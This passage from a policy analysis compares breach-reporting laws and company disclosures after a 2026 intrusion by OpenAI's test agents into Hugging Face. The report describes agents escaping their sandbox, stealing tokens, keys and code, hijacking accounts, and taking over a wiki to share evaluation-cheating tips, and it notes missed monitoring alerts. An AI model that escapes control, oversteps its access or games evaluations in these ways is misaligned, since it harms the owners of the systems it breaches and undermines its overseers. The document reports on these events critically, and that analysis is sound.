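That wording may be hard to apply when the intruder is an AI agent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A company could argue that such an intrusion involved no malicious actor, so it need not report the exploited flaw. The separate duty to report severe incidents would be harder to avoid because it does not depend on motive.

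The act also requires a manufacturer to tell affected users about the incident and what they can do. If it doesn't do so in time, the national response team may tell them instead. Outsiders can report an incident too. These last two provisions make exposure more likely, which in the earlier cost model can deter concealment better than a larger fine. But they work only if the response team hears of the incident, so a company that tells nobody may still escape notice.

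### American rules

All 50 US states wrote their breach laws mainly with identity theft in mind. California's law covers a person's name together with details such as a Social Security or bank account number. It also covers a username or email address together with a password that opens an online account. An access token opens an account without a password, so it does the same harm when stolen, but the law's wording does not clearly include tokens.

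The strictest public disclosure rule in the table is that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires listed companies to disclose incidents that a reasonable investor would consider important. Hugging Face is private, so the rule does not apply to it. If the sale to NVIDIA goes through, the rule will cover breaches of the platform, but few would be important enough to investors in so large a company to require disclosure.

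The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) was meant to give the federal government a broader view of attacks. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for completing it. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

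It is unclear whether the final rule will cover model-hosting platforms. The government has not released the draft, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a note by the American law firm Wiley Rein, lists which companies the rule covers among the questions still worth lobbying about. Even if the rule covers Hugging Face, users will probably learn little from it, because the act exempts the reports from public records requests.

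### Laws about AI incidents

SB 53 and Article 55 of the AI Act apply to companies that develop the most powerful models, so they would have covered OpenAI in July but not Hugging Face.

Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July agents injured nobody. OpenAI could argue that breaking into a website for exam answers does not show such a risk, though a regulator might reasonably disagree, given how far the agents got.

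The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and to people's fundamental rights. Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it sets limits of 15 days, two days for the most severe incidents, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, attributes the 15-day and two-day limits to Article 55.

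### A breach discovered on Monday 13 July

Suppose a platform learns of a breach on 13 July 2026, the day Hugging Face's staff cut off the agents. If every clock started that day, the deadlines would be:

| Limit | Date | Rules that use it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Tuesday 14 July | NIS2, Cyber Resilience Act |
| 72 hours | Thursday 16 July | GDPR, NIS2, Cyber Resilience Act, CIRCIA |
| Four business days | Friday 17 July | SEC rule |
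| 15 days | 28 July | SB 53 |
| 30 days | 12 August | California's breach law |
| One month after the 72-hour report | 16 August | NIS2, Cyber Resilience Act |

The GDPR and SEC deadlines start at different points. The GDPR's 72 hours begin when a company is reasonably certain that somebody has compromised personal data. If staff find an intruder on Monday but do not learn until Thursday that the intruder opened a user's files, the company can argue that the 72 hours began on Thursday. The SEC's four days begin when the company decides that the incident is important enough to report, and it may not delay that decision unreasonably.

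Now suppose the intruder took access tokens, source code and internal keys, but little personal data. This is roughly what happened at Hugging Face. In July 2026 the rules would have applied as follows:

| Rule | Did it apply to the platform? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Probably, because tokens belong to identifiable people and can open their private files |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Only if the tokens or files put those people at high risk |
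| NIS2 | Probably, because of the source code, if national law was in place |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, its reporting duties had not begun |
| State breach laws | Probably not, unless the files held one of the listed kinds of information |
| SEC rule | No, because the platform's operator was not a listed company |
| CIRCIA | No, it was not in force |
| SB 53 and AI Act, Article 55 | No, they apply to model developers |

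No rule in the table lists stolen internal keys as a loss that someone must report, even though the July intrusion showed that an intruder can do more damage with them than with almost anything else they take. The theft matters legally only for what the intruder does, or could do, with the keys.

### What could lawfully stay unpublished

An operator in this position could have reported to one or two European authorities, warned a limited number of users, and published nothing. It could have withheld how the intruder got in, how long the intrusion lasted, which source code was stolen and how many clusters the intruder controlled. Contracts with business customers might have required it to disclose more, but notices under those contracts are usually private too.

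Under Article 34 of the GDPR, a company does not have to tell the people affected by a breach if it has since acted to make the high risk to them unlikely to materialise. An operator that quickly cancels stolen tokens could claim this exception. The claim would be sound if nobody had used the tokens, but cancelling them would not remove the risk from private files that a thief had already copied.

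Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, the day the 72-hour limit expired, and said it had also reported the intrusion to the police. None of these rules clearly required it to do either.

There is a reasonable case for confidential reports. A company in the middle of an investigation will tell an authority more if it knows customers and attackers will not read the report. Authorities can also combine reports to spot an attack on many companies. But an authority cannot replace the secrets that users stored in a Space, so reporting to the government helps those users only if somebody warns them.

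### Whether compulsory notice works

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) tested the effect of the American state laws. States passed them in different years, so the study could compare changes in reported identity theft between states that already had a law and states that did not. It used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%.

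This benefit is modest, and the true figure may be higher or lower. A breach letter may prompt people to check their accounts and complain about a theft they would otherwise have missed, which would make the laws look less effective than they are. Thieves also use stolen data across state borders, so a law in one state may protect people in another.

*More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020), a later study of American breaches and identity thefts from 2005 to 2017, also found that breach notification laws slightly reduced identity theft. It found that security professionals learned more when attorneys general published the notices they received, which is an argument for making breach reports public.

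Notifying users should help more after a theft of access tokens than after a leak of social security numbers. A developer can replace a token in minutes, which makes the old one useless, while people whose social security numbers leak can watch their accounts but can't easily get a new number. The benefit depends heavily on how quickly developers are notified, so a 30-day limit designed for identity theft would be far too long.

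*The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) models companies that have little reason to report a breach voluntarily. In the model, the regulator audits companies and punishes those that failed to report a breach, but it cannot tell from an audit whether a company hid the breach or never noticed it.

This makes it hard to set the right penalty. Companies keep quiet if it is low, but a high penalty also falls on companies that did not know they had anything to report. Exempting those companies would give others a reason not to look too hard for intruders. Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be difficult for breach-reporting laws to produce a net benefit, even on optimistic assumptions about how useful the reports are.

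The result comes from a theoretical model rather than observed behaviour, and detailed logs may help an auditor more than the model implies. At Hugging Face, for example, the security system raised an alert during the intrusion. An auditor who found a record of such an alert followed by months of silence would have good evidence of concealment.

Requiring companies to disclose breaches may also make managers more secretive about other bad news. Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, found that companies became more prone to share-price crashes after their states passed breach laws. They attribute this to managers holding back other bad news until it came out all at once. The finding is a weak reason for exempting a private platform from these laws, because it concerns listed companies and a crash is only indirect evidence of what managers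 were hiding.

None of these studies examines model-hosting platforms. They provide stronger evidence for requiring fast notice to the people who can act on it than for requiring reports that only an authority will read.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took the first major legal action over the July intrusion. He sued OpenAI, whose agents had broken in, filing in San Francisco against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

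The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had already escaped.

Disclosure is a large part of California's case against OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

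OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including publishing technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His point about other labs is fair with regard to the risk itself, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

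The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents, the two defendants would owe about $265,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted each deceptive message separately, which could make the total far larger. The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which would probably matter more than the penalties.

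A suit over misleading promises is an awkward substitute for a reporting duty because it is easier to bring against a company that has said a lot about safety than against one that has said nothing. Lawyers may therefore advise other companies to promise less. The public nuisance claim avoids this problem because it concerns the danger itself.

A platform operator may often be free to say nothing about stolen source code or keys. But if its security advertising or its reassurances to users after a breach are misleading, the consumer law used in the suit could apply even if no personal data was involved.

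### Is there no standard for disclosing AI incidents?

OpenAI's best defence of its silence is that nobody had settled what it should disclose. It made this argument in September, after Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a little-used German website about programming. For roughly two months, the agents used the site to share tips on cheating in evaluations. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents.

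Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. It described the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model did not follow human intentions, and said the episode resembled cases it had already disclosed. It also argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents.

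This is partly true. Models misbehave constantly in training, mostly in trivial ways, and if a company published every case, the important ones would be hard to find. Without an agreed threshold for disclosure, the gap between 80 incidents and 27 is also hard to interpret, since many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor or nearly identical.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, agrees that existing American transparency laws would not cover these events but draws the opposite conclusion, that legislators should expand the laws so that the public learns of the next incident whichever company causes it. OpenAI promised a voluntary framework, which could help decide what counts as an incident, but the company would be free to ignore it when an incident was especially embarrassing.

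After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. OpenAI did not need an industry standard to answer, but according to Ryan, it refused.

The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. If it had, that would support the case for a legal duty to report. But the European report did little to inform the public, which learned of the incident from journalists.

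Congress has several AI bills before it but had not passed a federal law requiring developers to report such incidents by early December. A useful law could be narrow. When an agent enters or takes over somebody else's system, the developer could have to tell that system's owner within a day or two of finding out. The wiki's moderators were already deleting the agents' pages in June, and with a message from OpenAI they could have known whose agents they were dealing with.

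## What platforms said about their breaches, compared with what emerged later

Because the law lets an operator keep most details of a breach private, users depend on what it chooses to tell them. To disclose a breach well, an operator should notify users quickly, describe accurately how far the intruder got, tell them what to do, and openly correct any errors. An operator that publishes within days will make some mistakes, so it should be judged by what it could have known at the time.

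### The Spaces secrets notice of 2024

Hugging Face had disclosed a breach two years before the July 2026 intrusion. In its *Space secrets leak disclosure* of 31 May 2024, the company said it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces earlier that week and suspected that somebody had reached "a subset of Spaces' secrets".

Hugging Face published its notice on Friday, 31 May. The choice of day is weak evidence that the company wanted to limit attention. Companies sometimes release bad news on a Friday because fewer people read it over the weekend, but a company that finds an intruder early in the week and spends a few days writing a notice will also publish around then. According to SC Media, Hugging Face had already emailed the users whose tokens it had cancelled, and they were the people who most needed to know.

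The notice gave much less detail about scope. Hugging Face did not say how many Spaces, users or tokens were involved, how the intruder got in or how long the access lasted. TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* reported that the company had not answered TechTarget's questions by the time of publication. Hugging Face may not have known all of these facts that week, but it had cancelled "a number of" tokens and emailed their owners, so it must have been able to count those tokens.

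Hugging Face promised to keep investigating, but does not seem to have published any results. BTW Media later reviewed the public record and still listed the number of affected users, the route of entry and the final findings as unknown. It is also unclear whether anyone used the stolen secrets.

The advice to users was good. Hugging Face told them to replace "any key or token", which covered the keys to other companies' services.

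The company also said it had improved its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens, and that it would retire the older read and write tokens "in the near future". More than two years later it still offers both types, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents found 14 working write tokens in a public dataset on the platform. The system may have caught many other tokens, but these should have been among the easier ones to find.

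### Hugging Face's notice of 16 July 2026

Hugging Face published its next breach notice quickly, three days after cutting off the agents' access. Nobody had forced the company to publish. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible, and no journalist had reported the break-in.

Later accounts went well beyond the notice:

| What Hugging Face said on 16 July | What emerged later |
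|---|---|
| The intruder reached "a limited set of internal datasets" | The agents opened five customer datasets, an internal database and records of searches |
| It reached "several credentials used by our services" | One secret object alone held 136 keys |
| Nothing about source code | The agents downloaded four private code repositories and changed a branch in one |
| The intruder used two "code-execution paths" | One path read files and the other ran code |
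| The attacker's AI model was unknown | The agents ran on two OpenAI models |
| Container images and published packages were clean | No later account contradicts this |

Hugging Face said it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls this the correct level of certainty for a first notice, and that seems right for the datasets.

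The phrase "several credentials" is harder to defend. In the same notice, Hugging Face said that it had already used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events and "map the credentials touched". A company with such a map should have had a rough count, and few people would describe more than 100 keys as "several". However, the agents had encoded much of what they stole, so staff may still have been working through it. No public account gives the date when staff found the object with 136 keys.

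The failure to mention source code matters more. The agents downloaded the repositories early on 13 July, only hours before they lost access. If staff knew this by 16 July, they left out one of the worst losses. Otherwise, they could have said that they were still checking the source code, as they did for customer data. Instead, they wrote that the "software supply chain", which they defined as container images and published packages, was clean. A hurried reader could easily have thought this included the source code.

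The mistake about the file read seems more innocent because it did not make Hugging Face look better. Running hostile code on a company's machine sounds worse than reading a file from it. But the mistake could have misled operators of similar services, who might have isolated any code in uploaded datasets and left the file-reading route open until the correct description appeared 11 days later. Elastic treats the later description as a clarification, but Hugging Face does not appear to have amended the original notice.

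Hugging Face also wrongly suggested that the attacker was either a hosted model that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or an open model without restrictions. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's internal package store, through which the agents had escaped. It is unclear when staff noticed the address. One address among thousands of events is easy to miss, and naming OpenAI on that evidence alone would have been rash. OpenAI missed the connection too, and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

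Hugging Face gave users less help than in 2024. It advised them to review recent activity without saying which dates to check or what signs to look for, and it did not mention the keys to other services that they might have stored on the platform. Under the post, one reader asked how to receive future security notices, which was a reasonable question because most users have little reason to read the company's blog.

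### Did the notice change the subject?

The machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch argued on social media that the notice distracted from Hugging Face's own failings by dwelling on closed models that had refused to help the company's investigation. Hugging Face staff called this victim-blaming, and other people praised the company's openness.

The text gives Kirsch some support. Hugging Face wrote about 200 words on the refusals and fewer than 120 on what happened. It also had a commercial interest in the subject because it hosts open models, and it concluded that every defender should have one ready.

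The press and readers mostly followed the notice's emphasis on AI. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the break-in as one of the first documented attacks driven by an AI agent. The comments that remain under the notice are largely about AI, including which model to run and which *Terminator* film the attack resembled. None of these commenters asks how an intruder could have got from a dataset to the keys to several clusters.

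Hugging Face also described its repairs more fully than the faults behind them. It did not say that its alert system had failed over the weekend of the attack, though a careful reader could infer this from its promise of faster alerts. The company must have known about the failure by 16 July, because it had already fixed it.

Hugging Face did admit that the intruder got in through a flaw in its own software, and it apologised. Other companies could also use the information about refusals immediately.

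The charge of victim-blaming is an unconvincing reply to Kirsch. Hugging Face was plainly the victim of the intrusion, and Schneier on Security asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under American computer-crime law. But Hugging Face's users had entrusted it with private files and secrets, and they were entitled to ask how well it had protected that data, whoever broke in.

Hugging Face published a long technical account of its failings 11 days after the notice, which is the best evidence against Kirsch's reading. A company trying to hide those failings would hardly have done that. The notice had a skewed emphasis, but it does not look like the start of a cover-up.

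### OpenAI's statement of 21 July

OpenAI acknowledged its role one day after finding evidence that its agents were involved. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had taken part, and admitted that it had switched off some safeguards for the test.

The presentation was less candid. The headline read that OpenAI and Hugging Face "partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which could describe two companies responding to an attack by someone else. The statement included nothing specifically for Hugging Face's users, but it encouraged security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models.

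OpenAI also wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", just after describing the attack on Hugging Face. This was misleading. According to the company's own August report, the internal alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's systems, and staff did not connect it to Hugging Face until the next day, through the stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI knew all this when it wrote the statement, so uncertainty cannot explain the wording. It did acknowledge in the same statement that Hugging Face had disclosed the incident first.

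Citing two people familiar with the matter, Reuters soon reported that OpenAI had recognised its own agents only after reading Hugging Face's notice. A spokeswoman replied that the story had "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were, according to an excerpt posted by skybrian. The August report broadly supports Reuters on when OpenAI recognised the agents.

The biggest omission from OpenAI's 21 July statement was that, on 5 July, the company had found that agents had taken administrator control of the package store, which it then rebuilt. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI described the episode at a security conference in August, a month after discovering it. The company had records of the episode when it made the July statement, though the people who wrote the statement may not have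 understood how the two events were related.

OpenAI added dated updates above the original text. On 28 July it said that the "pre-release model" was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other evaluations. That day, the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud company, confirmed that the agents had broken into one of its customers' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI would have published the update that day without the press interest.

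These updates corrected the record well because readers could see both the old wording and the new, but they left gaps. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) credited Hugging Face with publishing the exact dates of the attack but was still waiting for other important dates.

### The timeline of 27 July and its corrections

Hugging Face's technical timeline was far more informative than its first notice. It included facts that reflected badly on the company, such as the 136 exposed keys, and others that reflected well on it, such as the 84 times its controls had blocked attempts to reach stores of credentials and cluster keys.

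The company soon corrected the timeline. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces the changes through the blog's public version history:

| Subject | Corrected account |
|---|---|
| Duration | The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face |
| Outside organisations | The people who maintain ExploitGym had no part in OpenAI's test, and an unknown third party had set up the outside server that the agents used |
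| The five datasets | Their names and files suggested a link to the test, but Hugging Face no longer described them as an answer key |

Hugging Face made the second and third changes on 30 July, three days after publication, and neither made the company look better. In the second, it cleared people whom readers might have blamed unfairly. In the third, it withdrew an appealing account that the evidence did not fully support.

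OpenAI had described the same events more confidently on 21 July, when it wrote that its models had obtained "test solutions" from Hugging Face's production database. Other summaries also kept this stronger claim. For example, Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* describes the five datasets as containing challenge solutions.

A public version history lets anyone check what a company changed and when. But few readers will think to look there, so a dated note on the page, like OpenAI's, is more useful to most people.

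### What OpenAI added in August

On 26 August OpenAI published its full report, 37 days after it had connected its agents to the break-in. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, published their own assessment the same day. Forlini (2026) reported the release in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, under a headline that also advertised a list of what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

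The report was much more open about OpenAI's mistakes than the July statement was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package store to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After the more serious discovery on 5 July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

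Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but said the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

This report also gives some of the clearest figures on the damage at Hugging Face, so the platform's users learned part of what had happened from the company whose agents caused the damage.

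It is unclear whether Hugging Face had dealt with all the stolen credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarised a conference talk OpenAI gave earlier that month. According to that summary, Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials that OpenAI found on 20 July, but the report confirms this for only two of them. The difference may come from the summary or from a simplification in the talk.

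### The accounts hijacked in May

On 16 September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had been testing Hugging Face's defences since the spring. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent German researcher, had found evidence that the agents took over two users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the platform's servers as early as 13 May. According to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), in which Claims Journal carried the story, other researchers agreed that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Neither these researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing succeeded or was part of the July attack.

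OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had already disclosed the 13 May event in its August report. This is only partly true. The report says that an agent used one exposed token to look for a file, but it does not mention a second account that day or any unusual files. It gives 26 May as the date of the earliest confirmed file that agents wrote to an outside platform. OpenAI may have missed the earlier activity, but an outsider found it without the company's internal records, so OpenAI could probably have found it too.

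Wiedermann-Moeller thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July intrusion if it had noticed the probing in May. That is possible, but OpenAI would also have had to act on what it noticed, and it carried on testing after seeing warning signs in late June and early July.

Hugging Face did not respond to Reuters. The files had gone to its servers, so it may have had records of them, although a platform that accepts uploads from anyone receives strange files all the time. After July it had a good reason to look for earlier activity by the same agents. OpenAI said it had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the owners of the two accounts. The July advice to review "recent activity" would probably not have led them to check as far back as May.

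The same story described an attack on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' role only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, discovered it. In the German wiki case, by contrast, employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged both incidents only after outsiders had come forward, so the two cases looked the same to the public.

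### Okta's growing count

At two larger software companies, the first account of a breach had already proved wrong. Okta, whose products manage employees' logins, announced on 20 October 2023 that an intruder had used a stolen credential to enter its customer support system. Some files there contained session tokens, which a thief could use to get into customers' accounts.

Okta was slow to recognise the breach. BeyondTrust, a security company and Okta customer, had warned Okta on 2 October after detecting an attack that used a stolen token. Okta later said its staff had spent two weeks checking log entries for files opened from support cases. The intruder had opened files from a general list, which the system logged differently.

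In early November, Okta said the breach had affected 134 customers, less than 1% of the total. On 29 November it said that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used the support system. Staff had recreated a report that the intruder downloaded, but they left a filter on, so their copy was incomplete. They found the error when they saw that the intruder's file was larger.

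This was a serious mistake, but Okta found it, explained it and published the correction. It also advised customers to take precautions, such as removing tokens from files before sending them to support, and later warned them to expect fraudulent emails.

Okta reassured customers too early in its October announcement. While still investigating, it told customers it had not contacted that the breach had not affected their systems or support tickets. Thousands of them later turned out to be on the stolen list. Okta's statement may have remained true in a narrow sense, since most of them lost only contact details.

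### Microsoft's uncorrected explanation

In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. The State Department detected the intrusion and told Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft announced it on 11 July.

On 6 September Microsoft gave its account of how the hackers had obtained the key. It said that a system had crashed in 2021, that the automatic record of the crash had accidentally included the key, and that the hackers had later found that record in a less protected part of the network. Microsoft admitted it had no logs proving the theft, but called this the most probable explanation.

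Microsoft had never found a crash record that contained the key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report, Microsoft admitted in November 2023 that the explanation was inaccurate but did not correct the blog post until 12 March 2024. By then the board had asked about a correction several times and was finishing its review.

The original error may have been honest, since investigators often have to work from a likely theory, but the delay in correcting it is much harder to excuse. For about four months, Microsoft knew that customers were relying on a wrong explanation. Those customers could reasonably have believed that the company knew how the key had leaked and had closed the gap, when it still did not know.

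Hugging Face made a similar mistake in describing how the agents first got in, but it published a better description 11 days later without pressure from a government board.

### Reluctance or uncertainty?

The cases differ in who brought out the later facts:

| First statement | Time before publication | What changed later | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, May 2024 | A few days after detection | Nothing known | Nobody |
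| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Three days after cutting off access | Wider losses and a different description of one route | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | One day after finding the connection | Earlier warnings and attacks on other services | OpenAI, journalists and outside researchers |
| Okta, October 2023 | 18 days after BeyondTrust's warning | Many more people affected | Okta |
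| Microsoft, July 2023 | 25 days after the State Department's report | A wrong explanation, published in September | The review board |

Known losses usually grew, but that does not prove that the companies were hiding anything, because investigators keep finding more of what an intruder did and even an honest count tends to rise. The wording of a disclosure matters more than whether the count later grew. If Hugging Face had written that the intruder reached "at least" some number of credentials, readers would have expected the number to grow, but it used "limited" and "several", which suggested that the number would stay small.

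A better test is whether the company already knew the fact it left out. Okta did not know how long the stolen list was, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI apparently did not know about RubyGems, so these were failures of investigation. But Hugging Face knew how many tokens it had cancelled in 2024 and that its weekend alert had failed in 2026. OpenAI knew in July that agents had already taken over its package store, and Microsoft knew for months that its explanation was wrong.

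The record therefore shows that the companies' uncertainty was mostly about what the intruder had done. They were also reluctant to disclose some facts, mostly their own mistakes, and fear of lawsuits may explain part of that reluctance. Hugging Face and OpenAI both became more open within weeks, which suggests that they were saving some of the missing facts for a fuller report.

All of these breaches became public, so they cannot show how often companies disclose nothing. Events in the months after July suggest that silence is fairly common, at least about AI agents. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, Anthropic and Meta said after OpenAI's disclosure that their own AI systems had also gone rogue. They might not have disclosed these incidents, or even looked for them, if the Hugging Face intrusion had stayed private.
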